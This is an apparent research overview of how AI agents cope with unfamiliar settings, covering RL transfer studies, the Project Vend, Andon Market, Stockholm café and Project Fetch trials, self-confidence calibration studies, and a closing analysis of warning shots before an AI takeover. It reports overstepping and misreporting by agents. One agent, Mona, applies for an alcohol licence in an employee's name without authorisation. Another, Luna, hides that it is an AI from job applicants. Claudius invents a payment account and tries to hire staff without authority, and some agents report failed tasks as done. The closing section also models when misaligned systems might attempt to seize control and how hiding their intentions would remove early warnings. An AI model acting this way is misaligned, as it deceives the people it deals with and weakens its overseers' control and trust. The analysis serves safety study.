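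Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Much of what the models learned through reinforcement learning therefore seems to have been how a particular environment works. That may be enough for a company that will use an agent in only one environment.

Training in several environments might get around the problem. When Xi and colleagues trained the WebShop model further in TextCraft, it reached 82.5 there and kept almost all of its WebShop score. But the model had then trained in both environments, so this result is little evidence of how it would perform in a third. Training in BabyAI still hurt performance on WebShop, even when the model had trained in TextCraft first.

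In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use its own notes, so that it might learn faster in a new task even if no earlier lesson applied. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote short notes after each attempt at a simulated science experiment and read them in some later attempts. In part of the training, the researchers removed the notes but still reinforced the good actions that had followed from them, so that the model also learned to act well without them.

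The researchers then moved the model from one kind of experiment to another, such as from comparing animals' lifespans to testing whether materials conduct electricity. Across three such moves, its scores improved by an average of 136% within ten rounds of note-taking, with no further training. A model trained with plain GRPO adapted less reliably and sometimes did worse than the untrained model. Three moves within one simulator are a small sample, and Liu and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

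### What is known about leading models

These four training studies used small models. The largest, Qwen3-14B, has 14 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues trained models of 3 billion or fewer and report single runs. A leading model solves more tasks before training begins, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward, and fewer environments may be unfamiliar to it. The effects could therefore differ in size, and perhaps even in direction, for a leading model.

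Most evidence on larger models comes from testing them as released. On the tasks that Singh and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.5's score on the changed tasks was 77% of its score on the originals, compared with 59% for the version of Qwen3-8B that adapted best. That figure doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's result comes from varied training, its size or something else, and its role in building the tasks also affects its score.

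Tests of stored experience give mixed results. Opus 5 carried most of what it learned into re-shuffled games, where it received a score after every episode and the underlying rule never changed. GPT-5.6 Sol lost seven points on WebShop after learning from failures that nobody had labeled as failures. Li and colleagues left the two highest-scoring models in their main test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, out of the comparison with unchanged games. Both models improved quickly over repeated episodes, but so did Sonnet 5 when the games stayed the same.

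## Agents put in charge of shops, a café and a robot dog

A business can't restart after a bad episode as a game can, because stock spoils, rent falls due, and disappointed customers may not come back. Since 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have between them put AI agents in charge of an office vending business, a boutique, a café and a robot dog. These trials lack the controls of the experiments described so far, but they exposed the agents to real-world problems, and the three businesses ran long enough for outsiders to see some failures stop and others recur.

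### A vending business in an office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, a trial they called Project Vend. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices, chat with customers and send emails asking for physical help. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

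Claudius found suppliers quickly. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it found two sellers of Dutch products. It started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one, and it refused requests for harmful items.

Claudius still lost money, and Anthropic lists several reasons. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes, which an employee had first requested as a joke, and priced them below what it had paid.

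Most of these mistakes don't count as first-contact failures, because an agent that invents a payment account would presumably do so in a familiar shop too. A better candidate is Claudius's decision to sell Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, since an agent that had never seen the office could easily have missed the fridge. But Claudius carried on as before even after a customer pointed out the problem.

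Claudius also mishandled discounts. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It could have kept a note of the decision, but Anthropic found that learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase. Anthropic also suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

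One episode fits none of these explanations. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. Parts of the set-up had misled Claudius, which had been told it was using email when it was using the chat service Slack, but nobody established that this contributed to the episode.

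### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a much more successful second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Its stock list always showed what it had paid for each item. It also had customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, a reminder tool, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London.

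In the first phase, Claudius answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its instructions later required it to research both before replying, which Anthropic counts among the changes that helped most. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

The procedure and the stock list both worked by making Claudius less reliant on a weak ability. It no longer had to remember what a cube had cost or decide for itself to look it up.

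Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic introduced another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item rather than part of it. It also approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money despite Seymour Cash. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so the manager was a poor check on Claudius. A merchandise agent was more useful, perhaps because it had a separate job and left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

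The agents remained naive about law and about people. An engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, and the agents were about to agree to one for 400 pounds when another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. Few people who stock an office fridge would have known that, so the mistake is weak evidence of how Claudius compares with a person. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone. The pay was well below California's minimum wage, which a shopkeeper there would be more likely to know than the onion law.

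In both cases the agents backed down once someone explained the problem. The agents in Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks did much the same when given a note about what had changed. Claudius could act on the relevant fact but had not realised there was anything to look up, and a research tool can't help an agent until it realises that.

Staff also talked Claudius into announcing that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reinstate Seymour Cash. Anthropic then lent the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Both failures came from people working against the system, and better records or price checks would do little to prevent them.

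### Who did the learning

Claudius had been running its shop for months by the end of 2025, but that experience probably explains only a small part of its improvement.

The model had changed twice, and so had the tools. The customers' behavior had also changed. Anthropic observes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. If they had asked a fifth as often and Claudius had granted the same share of requests, discounts would have fallen by 80% without any change in its judgment. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests there were. Andon Labs also helped Claudius profit on some tungsten cubes by buying a laser machine to engrave them in-house.

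In the first phase, people noticed that Claudius was quoting prices without checking costs, so they added a procedure to its instructions to prevent this. Anthropic compares such rules to bureaucracy, which preserves an organisation's memory of its mistakes. Claudius benefited from this memory without having learned the lesson itself. The customer records may have helped it remember more on its own, but no one measured their effect separately.

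With machines in several offices, the companies could have separated some of these causes. They could have run the old model with the new tools on one machine, and the new model with the old tools on another. On a third, they could have left both the model and the tools unchanged for months to test whether experience alone improved the results. Instead, Anthropic kept adjusting the system, which is sensible if the goal is a working shop but makes the results hard to interpret.

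### A shop with rent to pay

Luna's shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Unlike the vending business, it had rent and employees, and it didn't have a building full of patient customers. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave the agent $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna ran at first on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It monitored the shop through security cameras and communicated by phone, email and Slack.

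Hiring and branding went well from the start. Luna held about 20 interviews and arranged refuse collection and a security system, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It chose the name, the stock and the opening hours, hired contractors and commissioned a mural. Much of this work is searching, writing and talking, which language models do well, and the people the agent deals with can ask about anything it leaves out. The hiring was less successful in that Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI, because it expected the good ones to lose interest.

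Besides the gap in the opening weekend's rota, Luna's early mistakes included ordering so many candles that Bloomberg put them in the headline of *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to work on the shopfront. The Next Web suspects that a location menu on the review site Yelp led it to choose the wrong place, since Afghanistan comes near the top of an alphabetical list. If so, a clumsy interface caused the error, but Luna could still have caught it by rereading its choice before contacting the painter.

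In June, two months after the opening, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry department tried to buy mugs but found Luna offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to accept any form of payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which payment links failed and some messages went unanswered, and the mugs arrived broken. Andon Labs is partly to blame, because it built an obstacle into the shop that an ordinary boutique doesn't have. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, the shop has no technical need to route purchases through Luna, but the company wants customers to experience buying from an AI.

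Some weaknesses remained with newer models. By July, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. When an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna recorded "no issue". It had already recommended dismissing another employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told it to check the attendance policy Luna had written.

Forgetting the policy was a failure of memory, but Luna's response to the 91-minute delay is harder to explain that way, because Luna knew about the delay and chose to overlook it. That choice is more like Claudius's discounts than the gap in the rota. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson regards Luna's kindness to staff as a good thing, but also points to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. A shop can therefore lose money because its manager is either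 unable or unwilling to do something. Luna was lenient with staff, but Andon Labs still had to step in several times because the agent did not reliably observe labour law unless the staff watched out for it themselves.

The finances have been poor throughout. In April, Luna forecast that it would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Not long afterwards, the Observer reported Luna's estimate that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000. Actual revenue was lower, at about $20,000 in the five months to mid-September, or $4,000 a month. By then, just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. If Luna's estimate of costs was right, the shop would have needed about three and a half times its revenue to break even.

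The remaining budget may make the result look better than it was. Five months of costs at $14,300 a month would come to $71,500. If all the revenue went back into the budget, only about $60,000 had left the account, so Andon Labs may have covered some costs from elsewhere. The company also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of its models. Even with free rent, wages and stock, the shop's revenue would have covered little more than that bill.

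Pricing may explain part of the loss. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, told the Observer that Luna had done well at setting prices, but etailment found it charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. But a loss in an expensive shopping district is weak evidence about Luna's ability as a manager. Luna chose the stock but not the rent, and the founders never expected the shop to make much money. Nobody has given a human manager the same lease and budget, so it is unclear how much of the loss a better manager could have avoided.

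### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm a week or two after the shop. It gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of just over $21,000 and told it to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if it needed them.

According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Mona began by reading the lease and listing urgent tasks. It then arranged electricity and internet, hired two baristas, opened accounts with wholesalers, and obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* also reports that Mona obtained the permits. Luna had needed help with permits in San Francisco, but the two cases differ in the model, the city and the rules, any of which could explain the different results.

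Applying for a licence to sell alcohol tested Mona's conduct more than its competence. Mona applied in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it believed officials would give a person priority over an AI. By many measures of success, this would count as overcoming an obstacle, although nobody had authorised Mona to impersonate anyone.

Day-to-day purchasing went much worse. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, Futurism, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times in about two weeks and made up for it with expensive emergency deliveries. A barista had to come in on his day off to receive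 one of them at five in the morning. Mona also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees.

Only some of these failures count as first contact. The 120 eggs were ordered without knowledge of the kitchen, which the staff could supply. Mona may also have had to miss the first deadline to learn about it. But the deadline was no longer new after that, and an agent that learned from every failure would not have missed it five times. In the model of repeated attempts, Mona met this friction often and had a low chance of learning from it each time.

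Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. She says that when old orders drop out of that text, Mona forgets placing them. That could easily explain the ten orders in two days and the gloves. It is a less convincing explanation for the bread, since Mona could have missed a deadline by losing track of time even if it remembered every order. Claudius had received a reminder tool and better stock records in its second phase, which might have helped Mona too.

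Mona also made a mistake that better memory would not have prevented. It noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast and, according to Willison, ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The problem was real, but no cook would have chosen that remedy, or the high-speed oven Mona had suggested for the eggs. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". One of them nevertheless told Dagens PS (*Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*) that Mona was a surprisingly good boss, who communicated well and let him add his own dishes to the menu. Mona did message the baristas outside working hours, but a person who is good with staff can usually order bread on time, so this is a fairly clear case of uneven abilities.

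Early reports on the café's finances gave very different impressions:

| Period | What was reported |
|---|---|
| First week | 10,000 kronor in sales, about $1,068 |
| First two weeks | 44,000 kronor in sales, about $4,659 |
| Opening to about 12 May | Over $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 of the budget gone |
| November | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

If the figures are comparable, the café earned 34,000 kronor in its second week, more than three times as much as in its first. PYMNTS took the two-week figure as a sign that business was booming, but about 12,000 kronor of the café's early income came from two one-off deals. One customer prepaid for 300 coffees to give away, and a company paid to have a pastry named after it for three months. Sales seem to have been much slower over the following days.

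Much of the $16,000 in the May figures went on setting up the café. The lease required a deposit of about $13,000. If Mona paid it from this budget, most of the missing money was not an operating loss and might eventually be returned. The first month's sales and spending therefore couldn't show whether the café would be viable.

By November the evidence was clearer. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the fee for running the model matched or exceeded the day's revenue on many days. Better purchasing alone would not solve that problem. A café with fewer than ten customer purchases a day would struggle under almost any manager, although finding more customers is part of a manager's job.

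In late April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) described Luna's San Francisco shop as "reportedly profitable", but none of the published figures support this.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic ran Project Fetch, in which two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, programmed a commercially available four-legged robot to bring back a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic had first tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the job alone, but it got stuck trying to connect to the robot, before it reached the difficult parts.

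Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it move from one task to the next. The tasks included connecting to the camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and writing a program to detect the ball.

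| Who did the work | Four tasks that both teams had finished | All five tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Employees without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed |
| Employees with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

The employees had lost time choosing between ways of connecting to the sensors, while Opus 4.7 quickly found a good one. Much of its code worked the first time, and it wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude. It chose an outdated method for detecting the ball but worked around the problem, which probably explains why one run took much longer than the others.

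The model ran each task only three times. A model that succeeds three times out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The speed advantage is so large that more runs would be unlikely to reverse it, but Project Fetch doesn't show how reliably a model would connect to an unfamiliar robot.

Opus 4.7 failed to bring the ball back to the starting point. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it in the right direction, but it controlled the push poorly. The task requires the robot's controller to notice that the ball is drifting, relate the drift to the last command and adjust the next one. People could do this by hand after some practice, but the employees' own programs also failed at it, and only a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked. An expert would therefore see a gap in Opus 4.7's abilities, but a typical Anthropic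 employee would see that the model got as far as the employees had, and much faster.

Fetching the ball requires every part of the task to succeed, so a model that finishes the first five parts in twelve minutes still fails if the ball stays where it is. An observer who had timed only those parts would have expected success. A failed push does little harm, though, because someone can put the ball back and the model can try again. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very probably fetch the ball with more time and better supporting software.

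Opus 4.7 took minutes to do a task that its predecessor could not start. The improvement over 2025 came from a newer and generally stronger model, and possibly from better software around it, rather than from practice. Opus 4.7 had not spent ten months with the robot, and Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to train its models for robotics. Project Fetch is therefore good evidence that a failure on first contact can disappear between one model and the next, but it does not show how fast a model learns from trying.

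The robot also gives faster and clearer feedback than a shop does. The model can find out within seconds whether a camera is sending a picture. Luna may wait weeks to learn that its candles aren't selling, and even then the price or the location might be to blame. This difference could explain part of the contrast between quick success with the sensors and months of losses in the shop. Software agents similarly recovered from more of their mistakes when tests exposed them.

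### What the four trials have in common

| Trial | Worked early | Failed | Probable weakness or friction | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Finding suppliers, taking pre-orders | Selling below cost, giving discounts | Unchecked prices, poor memory, eagerness to please | Few weeks at a loss after new models, tools and procedures |
| Andon Market | Hiring, branding, finding contractors | Rotas, excess stock, late staff | Keeping track of schedules and rules, leniency | Newer models, but no profit after five months |
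| Stockholm café | Permits, suppliers, hiring | Bread, eggs, duplicate orders | Forgotten orders, ignorance of the kitchen | No profit after almost seven months |
| Project Fetch | Sensors and ball detection, with the newer model | Moving the ball home | Continuous control of movement | A new model did in minutes what the old one could not start |

These four trials are a small sample, and they are not independent. Andon Labs helped run three of them, so a flaw in how it builds agents could appear in all three businesses and look like a flaw in AI models generally. Three of the trials also used Claude models, which may share weaknesses.

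None of the businesses had a control, and their records are mostly lists of incidents. Five missed deadlines would be alarming if Mona had placed ten orders with the wholesaler, but less so if it had placed fifty. Without totals like these, nobody can calculate how often these agents fail or whether the rate is falling. Even basic facts are uncertain. SFist and The Next Web disagree on whether Luna's empty shift was on the opening day or the day after.

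Publicity distorts the evidence. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes the shop as having no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. The company's main business is testing models for AI developers, so attention helps it whether Luna succeeds or fails. Backlund has said he wants people to see how capable the agents are, while reporters have good reason to prefer failures such as the 3,000 gloves. Some customers come only because an AI runs the place, which raises sales in the opening weeks and makes those sales a poor guide to later demand.

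People also stepped in constantly. In Project Vend, they approved every purchase. At Andon Market, they helped with the set-up and reviewed the dismissal, and a separate system still alerts them when Luna breaks its rules. These precautions protect employees and customers, and removing them to get cleaner data would be irresponsible. But they also prevent failures that observers would otherwise have seen, and they can deprive an agent of the feedback it needs to learn. If Andon Labs published a log of every intervention, outsiders could at least see how often the agents needed help and whether they needed it less over time.

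## Attempting too early, and what failed attempts reveal

A weak ability leads to failure only when an agent attempts something that depends on it. Mona's ignorance of the kitchen cost money only because Mona ordered the eggs. An agent that knew its weak points could wait for a better tool, practise where mistakes do little harm, or ask someone first.

Whether an attempt is worth making depends on the chance of success and on what failure costs. If success is worth $G$, failure costs $L$ and the chance of success is $p$, trying pays on average when

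$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a good food order earns a café $10 and a bad one wastes $40, the agent should order only when its chance of getting the order right is above 80%. But it has to act on its own estimate of that chance. Even if it weighs the gains and losses correctly, an agent that overestimates its chances by 30 percentage points will attempt too early. It will place any order with a true chance above 50%, and at 50% it loses $15 per order on average.

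### What models predict before they start

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

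Calibration and discrimination are separate skills. A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks it gives itself a 70% chance of solving. It discriminates well if it gives higher estimates to the tasks it solves than to those it fails. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

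Barkan and colleagues tested whether failure makes models more careful by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Accepting only the contracts it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could look back at its earlier contracts and their results.

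Some models did become more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Stated confidence fell much less than the acceptance rate, and every model's average confidence stayed above 50% even though it could complete only half of the tasks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more without getting better at distinguishing contracts it would complete from those it would fail. This is possible because a model that ranks contracts moderately well gains nothing from the ranking if it accepts them all, but can earn more by declining the ones it ranks lowest. If it accepts only the higher-ranked half and 70% of those succeed, it earns 20 cents per contract offered.

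The models' decisions mostly fitted their own estimates, so the losses came from inaccurate estimates rather than bad reasoning about risk. The experiment probably overstates the models' ability to learn from failure, because they were told in their instructions that an earlier failure meant they had been overconfident. The models were also barred from reasoning before they answered, which could have made their estimates worse.

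Longer tasks produced larger errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three leading models of the time attempted 100 substantial software repairs. Another copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, when it could read the code but not run it, and again after seeing the finished repair. In a variant of the second estimate, the copy had instructions to look for bugs.

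| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished work did not clearly help. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance with only 100 tasks. Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad repairs, so subtracting a fixed amount from the original estimates would have worked just as well.

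In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared a large open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on terminal tasks and asked for an estimate from the task description alone.

| Model | Easier tasks: actual success | Overestimate | Harder tasks: actual success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
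| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates for the harder set by nearly as much as their success rates fell, but their estimates were much too high on both sets. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 gave the same estimate and solved the task 26 times.

If an operator knows that an agent usually overestimates its chance of success by 20 points, they can correct for it, but in a novel environment nobody has the record needed to calculate the correction. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), small models are overconfident on most tasks, while larger models are overconfident mainly on difficult tasks. If so, a strong agent's estimates are least reliable on difficult tasks, where it needs them more.

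### Doubts during the work

An agent that starts too early can still stop if it realises that things are going badly. Barkan and colleagues tested this by asking ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every action in a software task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they were failing. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

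Kaddour and colleagues found almost the reverse. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. But confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so stopping whenever it fell would also have ended attempts that were going to succeed. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy and told it to look for signs of confusion.

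Early doubt means little in research tasks partly because agents change direction. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard questions by searching the web. At the end of a run, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure did better than 0.60. In one set of questions, 87% of the runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, so an early estimate often concerned an approach that the agent later dropped.

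They recommend letting the agent finish, then starting again if its final confidence is low. This suits a web search, which takes only time and money to repeat, but it helps little when the agent has already paid for the stock.

### Waiting, practising and asking for help

Waiting makes sense only if something will change in the meantime, such as the arrival of a better model or of a person who knows the kitchen. Practice can improve an agent's skills, but it can also improve its forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at every step and scored each statement against the final result. With stated confidence $c$ and result $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), the basic reward is

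$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

The best policy under this reward is to state the true probability. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.79 on average if it says 30%, but only 0.57 if it says 77%.

In the simulated home ALFWorld, training reduced the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success from 0.42 to less than 0.12, without lowering its success rate. After training, the agent's confidence at the first step often predicted which tasks it would fail, but was much less reliable for distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task.

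This is good evidence that self-assessment can be trained, at least in a small model. But each model practised in the environment where Hathidara tested it and had many results to learn from, while an agent on its first day in a café has none.

Asking for help needs less preparation. Suppose that a task is worth $V$, the agent would succeed alone with probability $p$, a helper would raise the probability to $q$, and asking costs $c$. Asking pays when

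$$(q-p)V > c$$

If a task is worth $100 and asking a helper who succeeds 90% of the time costs $20, an agent with a true 22% chance of success should ask, because help adds $68 in expected value before its cost. If the agent estimates its chance at 77%, as Gemini 3 Pro did on average after its repairs, help seems to add only $13, so the agent carries on alone. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a fuller rule, in which a weaker model updates its estimate as it works and hands over to a stronger one. In simulations, that rule also failed when the weaker model's estimates were miscalibrated.

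*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this decision by withholding information that an agent needs and letting it ask a person. Leading models passed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The benchmark also penalises needless questions, because answering dozens of them could be as much work for a person as doing the task. Reinforcement learning made a 32-billion-parameter model better at both asking and completing tasks, and the gains carried over to other domains. Most of the lessons described earlier transferred poorly, so asking may be one of the more useful habits to train if this result holds for larger models.

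Telling an agent to be careful is a poor substitute for an accurate sense of what it can solve. The experiments in *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a confident or a doubtful sentence into a model's reasoning and recorded whether the model then answered alone or delegated. In the median experiment with open models, the models delegated 20.6 percentage points more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. Whether a model changed its mind on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem unaided.

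Models have some usable knowledge of their own limits. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests how models act on their confidence instead of asking them to report it. It finds increasingly strong signs of metacognition in leading models released since early 2024, though the ability is limited.

### Why failures might come before dangerous success

Overconfidence in AI systems might be useful to people who worry about such systems acting against human interests. Taking control of an institution, or of something much larger, would require many different abilities. A system with uneven capabilities might be brilliant at some of them, overestimate its ability at the rest, and try too early. Its failure would then alert people to the danger. Writers on AI risk often use the term "warning shot" for a failed attempt that does no serious damage and from which observers can learn.

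The argument gets stronger when there are many systems, because the first attempt comes from whichever one is most overconfident. Suppose that every system in a group has harmful aims and really needs 12 months of preparation. Each makes its own estimate, and the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3 months. If $\mu$ is the true requirement, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two systems, the expected time of the first attempt is

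$$E[T_{\text{first}}] = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n$$

Here $m_n$ measures how far the lowest of $n$ independent estimates usually falls below the average. It is about 0.85 standard deviations for three systems and 3.24 for a thousand.

| Number of systems | First attempt, independent errors | First attempt, errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | month 9.5 | month 11.2 |
| 10 | month 7.4 | month 10.5 |
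| 100 | month 4.5 | month 9.6 |
| 1,000 | month 2.3 | month 8.9 |

With a thousand independent systems, the first attempt comes almost ten months too early, even though the typical system judges its needs correctly. This would still happen if most of the systems became more accurate but a few remained badly overconfident.

Developers also replace models often, so a system might expect to lose its chance if it waits. That could lead it to act on a plan it knows is weak. Even a system with no harmful aims can give a warning by accident if someone gives it more authority than its abilities justify.

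### Why the warning may not come

Taking power, hiding one's intentions and judging one's own readiness are separate abilities, and AI systems won't necessarily develop them in the order the argument requires. If systems learn to hide their intentions and judge their readiness before they can take power, they will not try until they can succeed. People would then see no failed attempts, even if each ability improved smoothly.

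The self-assessment studies find that models' judgement of their own abilities currently lags well behind those abilities, which makes early failures more likely. Barkan and colleagues say that overconfidence limits the risk from several kinds of misaligned behaviour for now, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly. Hathidara's results suggest that developers can improve it on purpose, and they have commercial reasons to do so, since customers want agents that stop when they should.

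Another weakness is that a thousand copies of one model do not judge independently. In the table above, a correlation of 0.9 between their errors delays the first attempt from month 2 to about month 9. Even models from different developers may agree too much. Before the software repairs, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

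People may still get a warning when AI systems share the same judgement. If the systems are all overconfident in the same way, they may all act too early, and people would then face one large failed attempt instead of several small ones. If their judgement is accurate, people may see no failed attempt.

Fast progress can also shorten the sequence. With 100 independent systems, the first flawed attempt comes at about month 4.5. If a developer releases a much stronger system in month 3, and that system correctly estimates that it needs only one month, it could succeed in month 4.

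Observers also have to recognise a failed attempt as one. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence in an employee's name, an observer could reasonably have called it a bug, a shortcut or a deception. Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that a system has harmful aims, and that a strange incident is five times as likely if it does. One incident should raise their estimate only to about 5%. Three independent incidents would raise it to about 56%, but three symptoms of a single software fault would hardly raise it beyond 5%. People may be right every time they dismiss an incident as an ordinary bug, until the last one, but if they announce a crisis after every bug, they may find that nobody listens later.

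Some failures go unnoticed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that reported tasks as completed when the state of the system showed otherwise. Anyone who relied on those reports would have counted the failures as successes.

### Two views of early warning

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, debated how much warning people will get.

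Narayanan expects progress to be gradual because agents will have to learn many awkward details inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences and people are reluctant to be test subjects. On this view, failures will be frequent, public and mostly small. He compares the defences that people build against small problems to an immune system. Measures that only keep a danger away may leave people without such defences if they fail. If no early warning comes, he thinks the most likely reason will be that people weren't measuring the right things.

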